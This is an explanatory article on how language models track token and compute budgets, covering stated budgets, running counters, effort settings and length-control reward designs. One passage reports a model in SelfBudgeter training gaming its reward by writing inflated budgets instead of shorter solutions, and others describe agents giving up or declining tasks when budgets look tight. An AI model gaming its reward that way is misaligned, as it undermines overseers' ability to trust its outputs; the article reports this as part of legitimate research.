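# How language models know their compute budget: budgets stated in context and internally learned tracking

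## What a language model can observe of its own compute

A large language model is a neural network that writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Operators usually limit how many tokens a model may use on a task, because each token takes time and costs money. A model that has some information about the limit can plan around it, for instance by skipping a second check of its answer when few tokens remain. This information can be a number in the text the model reads, or the network can work out part of it internally. Both can lead to the same behaviour, so they are easy to confuse.

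Suppose two models solve the same hard problem and both finish just within 8,000 tokens. The first model's prompt stated this limit. The second model's prompt didn't mention a limit, but the network kept track of how many tokens it had written and finished in time. The transcripts may look alike, but lowering the limit in the first model's prompt to 4,000 should make that model shorten its work, while the second model's prompt has no limit to change. The second model also couldn't determine when to stop from a token count alone, so it must have acquired the 8,000-token limit some other way, most plausibly through training.

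A language model's substrate is the context window, software and hardware it runs on. It is an open question which kind of budget knowledge, stated in context or learned internally, could develop into a causal model of that substrate, if either could. Such a model would have to be good enough to predict the effects of changing a part.

### Generation and the software around it

A language model takes the tokens so far and computes a probability for every possible next token. Decoding software picks one and appends it, and the network runs again on the longer sequence. The network's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same across tokens and tasks. Its activations are the numbers it computes as it processes each token. An operation called attention lets the network use activations from earlier tokens when it processes later ones. In a standard transformer, the architecture behind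 most language models, nothing else carries over from one token to the next, so any information the network has about its own progress comes from the text, the activations computed from that text, or the weights.

The context window is the text the model can draw on while it writes, including what it has written in the current response. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* lists a window of one million tokens for most of the company's current Claude models and 200,000 for the others. If a recent Claude model fills the window mid-answer, generation stops.

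The harness, the software that feeds the model text and runs its tools, sets tighter limits. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists control mechanisms, including limits, as one of four elements that every agent harness must have. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps, calling tools and reading the results. The example in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) is a browser-based research agent that stops when it reaches a limit on time or on the number of loops. A limit that the surrounding software enforces is a cap, whether or not the model's context mentions it. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) sets its basic caps at 131,072 output tokens for a mathematics or programming problem and 393,216 for an agent episode, with further caps on model calls, tool calls and wall-clock time. Companies that serve the models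 can impose tighter caps on single stages.

A stated budget, which is a limit written once into the context, can differ from the enforced cap. Developers who use Claude can set a "task budget", which shows the model a countdown, and independently set a maximum number of output tokens per request. Anthropic's *Task budgets* explains that the countdown is advisory and Claude may overrun it to finish an action, while the maximum cuts the response off.

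Limits can also shape a model during training, even if the model never reads about them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, the program scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that scored well. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 1 to correct, finished answers and 0 to answers that were wrong or hit the limit unfinished.

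To find out what a network has computed internally, researchers train a probe, a small predictor that estimates some quantity from the network's activations. *How Much is Left?* (2026) restricts its probe to a single linear layer, so that a good prediction reflects the network's computation rather than the probe's. But *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) states that a probe tests only whether a model represents information, not whether it uses it. Researchers test for use by steering, which means changing the activations during a run and checking whether behaviour, such as the length of the answer, changes as a result.

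### Consumed, cap and required

Three quantities describe where a task stands against its budget, and two more can be derived from them. The last column uses the example of a model that has written 3,000 tokens under a cap of 8,000, on a task that will take another 6,000.

| Quantity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consumed, u | what the model has spent so far | 3,000 |
| Cap, B | the limit that the software enforces | 8,000 |
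| Required, R | what finishing the task will still take | 6,000 |
| Remaining, B − u | what the model may still spend | 5,000 |
| Slack, B − u − R | what will be left over at the end | −1,000 |

A model with 5,000 tokens left and a task that needs 6,000 more will run out before it finishes. To detect this shortfall, it needs both its remaining budget and a good estimate of the remaining work.

Papers use "remaining budget" for two of these rows. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean B − u. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean R, the total cost of the finished run minus the cost so far. For the model in the table, the first is 5,000 and the second is 6,000, so finishing the run would take 1,000 more than the budget has left.

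Consumed compute, u, is the easiest of the three quantities for a model to observe. If the context still contains a full record of the compute the model has used, u is a function of that text, and a network could in principle calculate it by counting. In practice, two problems interfere with this.

Tokens can leave the context after the model has used them. On older Claude models, and on Haiku models up to Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's servers strip the reasoning of earlier turns from the conversation before the next turn begins. Long agent runs also go through compaction, in which software replaces earlier text with a summary. Under a task budget, tokens used before a compaction within the same turn still count. Once tokens have been removed, the model can't get the right total by counting the visible text, so it needs to be given the figure.

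The value of u also depends on which tokens the budget counts. Anthropic's documentation gives an example of an agent run with three requests, in which Claude generates 15,000 tokens and receives 4,000 tokens of tool results. The task budget counts each of these tokens once, so u is 19,000. Lamb and colleagues count only the tokens the agent itself writes, which would make u 15,000. The method in *BOSS* (2026), which samples several answers and selects among them under a hard limit, counts both the prompt and the output of every call. Since an agent resends its growing history with each request, this method would count nearly 36,000 tokens for the same run. A model could therefore count its tokens correctly and still be wrong by a factor of two about how many its harness has counted.

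A model cannot infer its token cap from the work it has done so far, since the first 3,000 tokens of an answer can be identical under a cap of 8,000 and a cap of 80,000. Either someone states the cap, or the model relies on an expectation, learned in training, about what limits usually apply. That expectation will be wrong whenever an operator sets an unusual cap.

A model has to forecast its required compute, R. Lin and colleagues could measure R only after the fact. They let agents run without a budget and logged the compute used in each turn, then replayed the opening of each run and asked the same model to estimate a range for the compute still needed. They tested five models in four environments, and in all twenty combinations the models guessed too low more often than too high. R is also somewhat uncertain, since a second run from the same point might be longer or shorter. It depends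 on the model's own decisions too, which is largely why knowing the budget is useful. If the model in the table planned to use 1,500 of its 6,000 tokens to check its answer, it can skip the check, which lowers R to 4,500 and turns a shortfall of 1,000 into a surplus of 500.

### Why a token count only approximates compute

Tokens are the usual measure of a reasoning budget, and a model can observe them. They measure compute only approximately, because the amount of arithmetic the hardware performs per token is not quite constant.

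Most of it comes from the weights. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token, so a model with N weights needs about 2N operations per token however long the text is. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, made this count standard, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) still starts from it. Attention adds a second cost, because each new token has to be compared with all the tokens before it. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling*, put the two together:

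operations per token ≈ 2N + 4 · T · L · d

Here T is the number of tokens in the context, L is the number of layers in the network, and d is the combined width of the attention heads in one layer. The first term is fixed, and the second grows in proportion to T. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) give an attention term half as large, which matches the average over a whole text because the average token has only half the text before it. They left this term out of their compute estimates, which was reasonable for contexts of 1,024 tokens.

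It is less reasonable now, as Llama 3 405B shows. *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (2024) gives this open Meta model's dimensions as 405 billion weights, 126 layers and a width of 16,384. The weights take 810 billion operations per token. By the formula above, attention adds about 66 billion at the 8,000th token, an increase of 8 per cent. The two terms are equal at roughly 98,000 tokens. By the millionth token, attention needs ten times as many operations as the weights, so that token takes about eleven times the arithmetic of the first. The paper's totals for the whole million tokens are 4.1 × 10¹⁸ operations for attention and 8.1 × 10¹⁷ for the weights.

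Counting tokens is therefore a very good proxy for counting operations when the budget is 8,000 tokens, but a poor one for an agent that fills a million-token window, unless the architecture changes the calculation. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) points out two architectural differences that do. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their weights, so N must count only the weights in use. Mixtral 8×7B, for example, uses two of its eight "experts", or blocks of weights, for each token. Some networks also replace attention with layers whose computation per token does not grow with the length of the text.

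None of these figures appears in the text the model reads. The model may have seen published facts about its own architecture during training, but the stream of tokens looks the same whatever N is. Elapsed time is also missing from the text unless the harness writes it into the context. The same 3,000 tokens may take ten seconds on one machine and a minute on another, and the transcripts will be identical. So a model that tracks its compute from the text alone is tracking tokens.

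### Where budget information can sit

Budget information has four possible locations, and they differ in who can change it and how long it lasts.

A language model can get information about its compute budget from text that someone supplies. The simplest form is a stated budget. A running counter also updates the figure while the model works. In the experiments of Lamb and colleagues, the software subtracts what each turn used from the remaining budget and writes the result into what the agent reads next. An experimenter can easily edit supplied text, but it is only as accurate as the software or person that produced it.

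A language model can get information about its budget from text it has written itself. For example, it may note in its reasoning that half the budget is gone, and read that note again 2,000 tokens later. The ranges that Lin and colleagues elicited are statements of this sort. Nothing ensures that such a note matches the harness's figures, although it looks like a counter.

A model's activations can contain information about how far it has progressed through its reasoning. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) divided reasoning traces into ten equal parts and trained linear probes to predict which part a token belonged to. The probes worked to some degree, but less well on longer traces. To count as internal tracking, the network must also calculate how much compute it has used or has left without reading it from a counter, and then use the result.

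The last location is the weights. They do not change during a task, so they cannot hold u, which changes with every token. They can hold a procedure for counting, an estimate of how long problems of a certain type tend to take, or a tendency to stop at about the length that a training cap allowed. Zavidnyi and colleagues call this tendency budget internalization when the model stops benefiting from compute beyond the cap. A model can have the tendency without representing the cap.

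Real systems often combine several of these. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 receive a running counter of their context window, and Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*, an earlier version of its documentation, states that training taught Claude to use it. Claude reads the number in the text, but its ability to act on that number is in the weights. Models don't always have this ability without training. The small models that Lamb and colleagues started from received the total and remaining budget at every turn but struggled to succeed within it until training rewarded them for doing so. The second of the two models at 8,000 tokens would also be a combination, because its count would be in the activations and its stopping point would be in the weights, since no one stated it.

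## Budgets stated once in the prompt

A stated budget reaches the network as tokens, like the rest of the prompt. If the prompt ends with "Think for 2,000 tokens", the network can attend to that sentence at every later step, so the number can influence the whole answer. A model that uses it has a policy conditioned on a number, meaning a probability distribution over answers that depends on two inputs:

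p(answer | question, B)

Here B is the number in the prompt, whether or not any software enforces it. An experimenter can check whether a model follows its budget by changing only B and comparing the lengths of the answers.

### Models without budget training

Marjanovic, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, ran this check on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. They gave it the problems of AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, and asked it to think for around 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 or 32,000 tokens. In the prompt, they told R1 to finish within 100 tokens of the budget, take the budget very seriously and keep track of it.

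R1 generated about 8,000 thinking tokens whatever budget the prompt stated. Raising the budget from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens lengthened the average response by about 20 per cent, and raising it from 2,000 to 32,000 added only another 5 per cent. Accuracy did not correlate with the budget, and two other wordings of the instruction gave the same pattern. Across all these experiments, R1's output mentioned the budget only once, in a passage about trying to keep within 16,000 tokens and perhaps needing to look for another approach.

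The likely reason is that DeepSeek's training reward depended on the answer's correctness and format, so a response that overran a stated budget by 7,000 tokens lost no reward.

Zavidnyi and colleagues found something similar in Qwen3.5-4B, a small Alibaba model from 2026. They inserted a sentence at the start of the model's reasoning that gave it a budget of 4k or 16k tokens, while the real cap stayed at 64k. The model averaged 27.3k tokens on AIME problems without the sentence and 23.4k, about a seventh less, with either budget. The sentence therefore seems to have worked as a mild request for brevity. Accuracy barely changed, at 76.1 per cent without the sentence, 76.1 with the 4k budget and 77.2 with the 16k budget. In a related test, putting the sentence in the user's message or the system prompt instead made little difference.

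### How training ties length to the number

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, published a recipe that several later projects reuse or compare themselves with. They started from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights and a set of 40,000 mathematics problems. To each problem they added the instruction "Think for B tokens", with B drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. For the version called L1-Exact, the reward was:

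r = c − α · |B − n|

The term c is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and n is the length of the response. The constant α, set to 0.0003, is the penalty for each token by which the response misses the target length. A miss of 100 tokens lowers the reward by 0.03 and a miss of 1,000 lowers it by 0.3, so a correct answer earns more than a wrong one of exactly the target length unless it misses by more than 3,333 tokens. The penalty applies whether the response is too long or too short. It also applies to wrong answers, so the model gains from hitting the target even on problems it can't solve.

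Training favours responses that score above the average for their prompt. Suppose the model solves a problem correctly twice, once in 600 tokens and once in 2,800. If the prompt specified 500 tokens, these responses score 0.97 and 0.31. If it specified 3,000, they score 0.28 and 0.94. No single length scores well on both prompts, so training pushes the weights towards making response length depend on the number in the prompt.

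Users often want a ceiling rather than an exact length. For L1-Max, Aggarwal and Welleck used a different reward:

r = c · clip(α · (B − n) + δ, 0, 1)

The clip function keeps the result between 0 and 1, and δ is 0.5. If α has the same value as before, a correct answer earns 0.5 at the limit, 0.65 at 500 tokens under it, 0.35 at 500 over and nothing at 1,667 over. A wrong answer earns nothing at any length, because c multiplies the whole expression. Aggarwal and Welleck made the penalty gradual because a hard cutoff would have given the training algorithm too little to learn from, and they chose δ so that a correct answer slightly over the limit still scores higher than a wrong one. They trained L1-Exact for 700 steps, then trained it for another 120 to get L1-Max.

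Starting from the exact version may matter a good deal. Marjanovic and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion weights on CountDown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. They added a length term to the usual rewards for correctness and format, and tried two forms of it:

- MaxLength paid 1 for any response shorter than the budget.
- MaxDiff paid 1 only for a response within 100 tokens of the budget. The researchers began with a tolerance of 600 tokens and narrowed it over the first 1,000 steps.

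Under MaxLength, the model learned to write very short responses. This isn't surprising, since a 50-token answer satisfies every limit above 50, so the model can ignore the stated number. Only MaxDiff trained the model to follow the budget consistently. Stating the budget in the training prompts without rewarding the model for meeting it did not work. MaxDiff was also the only reward under which the model became more accurate with a larger budget, but it remained less accurate than a model trained on the original reward alone.

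The reward for L1-Max also favours short answers, but it gives no credit for short wrong ones, and it is applied to a model that already matches its length to the number in the prompt. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes the same sequence for a commercial model from the Korean company Naver, with about 300 steps on the exact reward and then about 100 on the maximum one. Naver's team drew B from only five values between 1,024 and 16,384 so that the model would learn faster. A model trained this way could in principle learn a separate response to each of the five values without learning to handle other budgets, such as 3,000 tokens.

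A model can also set its own budget. In *SelfBudgeter*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained models to write a token budget before the solution, though a user who wants a particular limit can fill in the budget field instead. In the first stage of training, which used no reward, the researchers collected correct solutions and put each one's true token count in the budget field before it, so the model learned from examples whose budgets matched their lengths.

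The reward stage that followed had a loophole. A correct answer scored best when its length was at the lower edge of a tolerance band around the budget. With a tolerance of 50 per cent, a 1,000-token solution scored best with a budget of 2,000 tokens. The model could raise its score by writing a larger budget instead of a shorter solution, and it began to do so late in training. To counter this, Li and colleagues narrowed the tolerance as training went on.

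### Training with a single number

In L1's training, B varies from prompt to prompt. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses one value for all prompts and lowers it during training, because the goal is to reduce the compute used for reasoning rather than to make it adjustable. Each prompt includes an instruction to use exactly the current budget. The length reward rises linearly until the response reaches the budget, then falls to zero at twice the budget. But since every prompt contains the same number at any point in training, a model could ignore it, gradually shorten its responses, and get the same reward, so it has little reason to make its length depend on B.

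Zavidnyi and colleagues also trained checkpoints, or saved versions of a model, on a single stated budget each. Every training prompt for one checkpoint stated a 4k budget, and the software cut responses off at that length. They then tested this checkpoint under a 64k cap, with and without the budget cue in the prompt, and did the same with a second checkpoint trained on a 16k cue.

| Qwen3.5-4B version | Mean length without cue | Mean length with cue | Accuracy without cue | Accuracy with cue |
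|---|---|---|---|---|
| No budget training, 4k cue | 27.3k | 23.4k | 76.1% | 76.1% |
| No budget training, 16k cue | 27.3k | 23.4k | 76.1% | 77.2% |
| Trained with 4k cue | 5.6k | 2.5k | 52.2% | 38.3% |
| Trained with 16k cue | 10.6k | 9.3k | 65.0% | 59.4% |

The cue more than halved the length of the 4k checkpoint's response and lowered its accuracy by 14 points, although the software would have allowed another 60,000 tokens. Most of the shortening did not depend on the cue. Without it, the checkpoint still averaged only 5.6k tokens, compared with 27.3k for the original model, which suggests that training had built much of the cap into the weights.

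It is also unclear whether the number in the cue affected the model's behavior. Each checkpoint's prompts contained only its own number, so a model that had learned to be brief whenever the prompt mentioned a reasoning budget would have behaved the same way. Telling the 4k checkpoint that it had 16k tokens would help distinguish the two explanations.

### How closely the lengths match

Aggarwal and Welleck tested L1-Exact with targets of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens. On mathematics problems, its average length was within about 3 per cent of the target. This average understates how far individual answers miss, because overshoots and undershoots cancel out. The root-mean-square error, which counts misses in either direction and gives large ones more weight, was 18.4 per cent, so an answer to a request for 2,048 tokens typically misses by some 370 tokens.

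Another 500 steps of training reduced the root-mean-square error on mathematics to 10.0 per cent but did not change the average error. The resulting model kept more strictly to its budget and did slightly worse on problems at large budgets. Aggarwal and Welleck suggest that it was less able to write at length when a problem was hard.

L1's control over length weakens outside mathematics, the only subject in its length training. Its average length error was 21 per cent on general reasoning tests and 41 per cent on general knowledge questions. Extra training roughly halved both figures. The largest errors occurred with large budgets on quiz-like questions, where long reasoning seldom helps.

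Li and colleagues trained their own copy of L1-Max, using a different starting model and different problems, and told it to use at most 3,600 tokens. It averaged 572 tokens on school word problems, within that limit, but 5,214 on AIME 2025, 45 per cent over it. This copy may be worse than the original, but it shows that the length of a model's answers can still depend heavily on the difficulty of the problem after training on stated limits.

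### Counting tokens or writing more tersely

The prompt states the budget B but not u, the number of tokens used so far. Unless the harness adds a running counter, the model can meet its target in two ways.

A model given a budget of B tokens can track its usage, compare it with B, and wrap up when the two get close. Alternatively, it can use B to choose a style of writing, such as a quick solution without checks for 500 tokens or a thorough one with several checks for 3,000. It then stops when the solution is complete, without counting tokens. If training has calibrated the styles well, the lengths come out right on average. The rewards above depend only on the final length, so responses of equal length earn the same reward under either method.

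The two methods should differ in how much response lengths vary. In an invented example, two models answer many problems with a stated budget of 2,000 tokens. The first adopts a style that uses 50 tokens per reasoning step, and the problems take an average of 40 steps in that style, with a standard deviation of 12 steps. The second tracks its token usage with a typical error of 5 per cent. It uses spare tokens on easy problems for extra checks and cuts its reasoning short on hard ones.

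| Illustration, B = 2,000 | Terse style, no count | Running count |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Standard deviation | 600 | 100 |
| Range for about two thirds of answers | 1,400 to 2,600 | 1,900 to 2,100 |
| Problem that needs 30 steps | 1,500 | about 2,000 |
| Problem that needs 60 steps | 3,000 | about 2,000 |

Both models hit the target exactly on average, so a test that reports only the mean would not distinguish them, but the scatter is 30 per cent of the target for the first and 5 per cent for the second. The last two rows show a further sign of whether a model keeps a count. Without one, its longest answers go to the problems that need the most work, but a good count largely removes that link.

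The difference matters when software enforces the limit. If lengths follow a bell curve and no more than one answer in twenty may exceed 2,000 tokens, the model without a count has to average about 1,340 tokens, while the model with a count can average about 1,850. This may partly explain why the 4k checkpoint averaged only 2.5k tokens when it was given its cue. In training, an answer that ran past the cutoff earned no reward and finishing early carried no penalty, so a model with poor control over its length did best by staying well below the limit.

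L1-Exact's scatter on mathematics was 18 per cent at first and 10 per cent after more training. Both figures fall between those of the two invented models, but they don't show which method L1 uses. A model that keeps no count can still narrow its scatter by estimating from the question that a problem will need 60 steps and spending 33 tokens on each. A model that counts badly will have a wide scatter.

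Other evidence shows that L1's style does change with the stated budget. Aggarwal and Welleck compared the vocabulary of its answers at 512 and 4,096 tokens. Relative to length, words associated with checking and self-correction were about twice as frequent in the long answers, and words for drawing conclusions were two to ten times as frequent. In one published example, L1 had to add 104,976 and 186,624. With a budget of 512 tokens, it wrote 391,600, didn't check the sum, and gave a wrong final answer. With 3,600 tokens, it got 291,600, confirmed the result, and solved the problem.

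L1 also misses its requested length by more on general knowledge questions, which fits a learned style of answering better than it fits counting tokens. If L1 counted tokens, it could fill 3,600 on any subject by repeating its checks, whereas a style learned from competition mathematics would produce shorter answers when there is less to work out. This isn't conclusive, since L1 might count tokens and still stop early on subjects where training never penalised it for doing so.

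The best hint that a model counts its tokens comes from the CountDown model that Marjanovic and colleagues trained with MaxDiff. In one response, with a budget of about 300 tokens, the model found the right equation, checked it, and then wrote that it would see whether it was within the budget. It concluded that it had stayed within 300 tokens. Marjanovic and colleagues read this as a sign that the length reward made the model more aware of its token usage.

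That reading may be right, but the response states only the conclusion, without a count. The sentence could report something the network had computed, or it could be a stock phrase that training reinforced because it tended to appear in responses of about the right length. The rest of the response looks like padding, since the model repeated the same sum several times after finding the answer. To pad by the right amount, the model would need either some sense of its progress or a habit of repeating itself a certain number of times, and we can't tell which from the transcript alone.

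### Effort levels

Several companies offer named effort settings, which let developers ask a model to do more or less work without choosing a number of tokens. Anthropic's *Migration guide* lists five for Claude Opus 5: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. According to Anthropic's documentation of the setting, most Claude models default to high, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 default to medium. The level affects all the tokens in a response, not only the reasoning.

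A label with five possible values replaces B in the notation above. The label is much coarser than a number and easier to follow. "Medium" has no unit, so there is no count to track or exceed. The model only has to change its style. At high effort, a Claude model spends as many tokens as it needs for an excellent result, which may be a few hundred on one task and tens of thousands on another.

Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* recommends low and medium effort for narrowly defined work or where price and speed matter, but warns that the model will be less capable on harder tasks. The *Migration guide* mentions diminishing returns at max effort and a tendency to overthink simple tasks.

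The effort level doesn't indicate the cap on output tokens, which developers set separately. For Opus 5 at xhigh or max effort, Anthropic advises developers to start with a cap of 64k tokens so that the model has room to think and act. If a developer chooses max effort but leaves the cap at 2,000 tokens, the model will start a long piece of reasoning and the software will cut it off.

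## Counters updated while the model works

A budget stated once in the prompt leaves the model to work out u for itself. With a running counter, the harness does the subtraction, so the model never has to count from the beginning. At any moment:

remaining = b − s

Here b is the latest figure in the context, and s is how much of its budget the model has used since that figure appeared. The model can read b and has to estimate only s.

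Anthropic's documentation from October 2025 describes the cycle for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5:

1. At the start of a conversation, the software inserts a line with the total, normally 200,000 tokens.
2. Claude works until it calls a tool, for example to open a file.
3. After the call, the software counts the tokens in the conversation and inserts a line such as "Token usage: 35000/200000; 165000 remaining".
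4. Claude reads the line and chooses what to do next, perhaps opening another file or starting on the final answer.
5. That choice uses more tokens, and the next tool call brings a new line.

Suppose Claude has written 4,000 tokens since the line in step 3, and its estimate of that number is off by 20 per cent. Its estimate of the remaining budget will then be off by 800 tokens. Without the counter, a 20 per cent error over all 39,000 tokens would make it off by 7,800. Budgets in tool calls are even easier to track, because an update follows every call, so s is zero whenever the model chooses its next one.

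A model can therefore pace itself well under a counter with hardly any internal tracking, though it still has to forecast R.

### Claude's two counters

The counter in Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 measures space in the context window, which isn't quite the same as compute. Anthropic's servers strip earlier reasoning from the window, so Claude may have generated many more tokens than the window still contains. The counter is useful for deciding whether another file will fit, but it is a poor guide to how much compute the whole job has used.

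Anthropic's training was meant to keep these models working until the context window was nearly full, but its documentation gives no measurements of how much the counter helps. The counter may not prevent every misjudgement, since Cognition, which makes a coding agent, reported that Sonnet 4.5 underestimated how many tokens it had left.

Task budgets, which Anthropic offered in beta on four Claude models in June 2026, track token use across a whole job. In Anthropic's example, a job with three requests uses 19,000 counted tokens, and the countdown falls from 100,000 to about 95,000, then 88,200, then 81,000. The service shows the countdown to Claude but leaves it out of its responses to the developer.

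If the countdown shows a budget that is clearly too small for the task, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding, Claude may decline the task, reduce its scope or stop early with a partial result. This looks like a refusal to the user, and Anthropic advises developers to raise the budget before they look for another cause.

### Adding a counter without training

Claude was trained with its counter, so its behaviour doesn't show what a counter does for a model trained without one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* without training the models, using a small add-on called Budget Tracker. Their main agent answers hard questions by searching the web and opening pages, with a separate limit on each tool. After every tool response, the tracker adds a line with the number of calls used and remaining for each tool.

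The tracker was also tested on customer-service conversations and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. The table shows the share of tasks each agent got right. Its web-search results come from BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that take persistent searching.

| Task and model | Limit on tool calls | Without tracker | With tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 per tool | 10.3% | 12.8% |
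| Web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 per tool | 12.6% | 14.6% |
| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 47.8% | 55.5% |
| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 59.0% | 63.2% |
| Software repair, Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% |
| Software repair, Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% |

The largest gain came where the limit was tight. Without the tracker, the software agent averaged 46.0 calls under a limit of 50, so many of its runs must have ended at or near the cutoff. With the tracker, it averaged about the same number of calls (45.7) but solved 50% more tasks, most likely because it finished more of its repairs before the cutoff.

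In web search, the usual problem was stopping too soon. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.8 searches with a limit of 30 and 14.2 with a limit of 100, because it judged that it had an answer or was stuck. At the limit of 100, the tracker raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 points across three models and three sets of questions. The spread between repeated runs reached 2.3 points, so some of these gains could be chance, but accuracy rose in all nine combinations of model and question set.

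It is less clear how much of this is due to the counter, because Budget Tracker also gives the agent advice at the start. The advice is to send three to five varied queries at once when at least 70 per cent of the budget remains, and one focused query when 10 to 30 per cent remains. The comparison agents had neither the advice nor the budget figures. An agent given the advice and a single statement of the limit might have done nearly as well by counting its own calls.

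### Training agents on varying budgets

The small models that Lamb and colleagues started from did badly even with a counter. With 36 steps, the largest budget tested, the version with 9 billion weights solved 37 per cent of tasks within budget, and the version with 4 billion solved 19 per cent. Liu and colleagues got gains without training, possibly because their models were much larger, though their tasks also differed.

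Lamb and colleagues trained agents mainly on AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web apps that an agent operates by writing Python code. They trained a separate model for each resource they limited: steps, calls to the apps, and tokens. For each task, they randomly drew one of six budgets, all chosen from the range that an agent without budget training typically used. For the larger model, the step budgets ran from 10 to 29 and the token budgets from 896 to 3,904.

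They compared ten rewards that depend on the budget. The four below show the main trade-offs. The last column shows how far each method's share of tasks solved within budget fell below the best method's at each budget, in percentage points, averaged across budgets.

| Reward | What it pays | Average gap to best |
|---|---|---|
| Trunc | 1 for success, but software stops the attempt at the budget | 7.56 |
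| Gate | 1 for success within budget, 0 otherwise | 3.33 |
| Gate-Neg | as Gate, but −1 for any overrun | 6.00 |
| Dual | 1 for success, less a penalty that grows with how often and how far the model overspends | 2.92 |

Trunc and Gate both reward only success within budget. Gate lets an attempt continue past the budget but gives it no reward, so training makes the extra actions less likely. Under Trunc, the software always stops the attempt when the budget runs out. Lamb and colleagues point out that staying within budget in training is then no evidence that the model has learned to stop.

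Gate-Neg generally produced the agents that kept to their budgets most reliably, but they solved fewer tasks. This is because a failed attempt within budget earns 0 and a success one step over earns −1, so a model near its limit scores higher by giving up than by risking one more step.

The researchers also trained a control model on task success alone. It received the same budget messages as the other models but used about the same amount of compute regardless of the budget stated. Reading a counter for thousands of attempts was not enough to make the model respond to it without a penalty for overspending.

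A step can contain several app calls, and models that did learn to respond saved steps by grouping more calls together when they had fewer steps. Under three of the better rewards, agents made around 1.9 calls per step when they had 10 steps and 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32. The control made about one call per step throughout. In one training attempt, an agent with two of its 15 steps left noted that it could put several deletions into one step, and did so.

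The skill carried over to budgets not used in training. Lamb and colleagues tested step budgets from 4 to 36 and call budgets from 6 to 36, including values below, between and above those used in training. They tested token budgets only between the training values. In each case, the better methods kept their advantage in both success and compliance.

Success also rose with the budget, and on a harder set of AppWorld tasks the larger model kept improving beyond 29 steps. That rise is weak evidence by itself, because a model that ignores the number also succeeds more often when the limit is looser. The comparison with the control is better evidence, since the control had the same limits.

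Without further training, the agents that had learned step budgets on AppWorld also did better than the control on ASTRA, a separate benchmark of 3,116 personal-assistant scenarios. The researchers had adapted ASTRA to the same Python interface, which made the transfer easier. They didn't test transfer between types of budget, so it is unclear whether an agent that learned to ration steps would also ration tokens if its counter switched to them. Testing this would give good evidence of how general the skill is.

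Two weaknesses limit what these results show about counters. Most methods had only one training run per setting, and when the researchers repeated one method, its runs differed by around ten points at medium budgets, so small gaps between rewards mean little. The researchers also never removed the counter or the advice in the prompt, which included an instruction to group calls. An agent with a step budget could have managed with the total alone by counting its earlier turns in the transcript.

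### Markers at fixed fractions

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *BudgetThinker* that stating the budget once, as L1 does, isn't enough for precise control. They compare training with and without a counter that reports only the fraction of the budget remaining. Their prompt states the budget, B, and the decoding software inserts a special token each time the model completes another eighth of it. The first special token means that seven eighths remain, the next six eighths, and so on down to one eighth. The software inserts one every 250 tokens when the budget is 2,000, and every 1,250 when it is 10,000. To get the number of tokens left, the model has to multiply the fraction by B.

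The markers arrive in the middle of a single piece of reasoning, where an agent's counter would usually have nothing to report. An ordinary model has never seen them, so Wen and colleagues first trained theirs on about 41,000 solved problems with the markers already in place. They set the budget for each one by rounding the solution's length up to a multiple of 50. Reinforcement learning followed, with this reward:

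r = 0.7 · correct + 0.15 · format + 0.15 · max(1 − γ · ((B − n) / B)², 0)

Each of the first two terms is either 1 or 0, and n is the length of the answer. The constant γ is 1 for answers within the budget and 16 for answers over it. An answer 25 per cent too short receives 94 per cent of the length reward, while one 25 per cent too long receives none.

Wen and colleagues began this stage with a budget of 6,000 tokens and lowered it to 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000, then finished with a mixture of all four. The table shows how often the smaller of their two models, with 1.5 billion weights, finished within budget on 500 mathematics problems.

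| Reinforcement learning so far | B = 2,000 | B = 4,000 | B = 6,000 | B = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 only | 47.0% | 67.8% | 76.2% | 85.6% |
| 6,000 down to 2,000 | 86.8% | 95.4% | 97.2% | 98.6% |
| Final mixture added | 79.8% | 95.4% | 95.0% | 97.2% |

All three versions had the markers, but the first still overran a 2,000-token budget more than half the time. The later versions also did better at 10,000 tokens, a budget that this stage of training never used. The skill may have transferred, or practice with small budgets may have made the model briefer in general, which would improve compliance at every budget whether or not the model attended to the markers.

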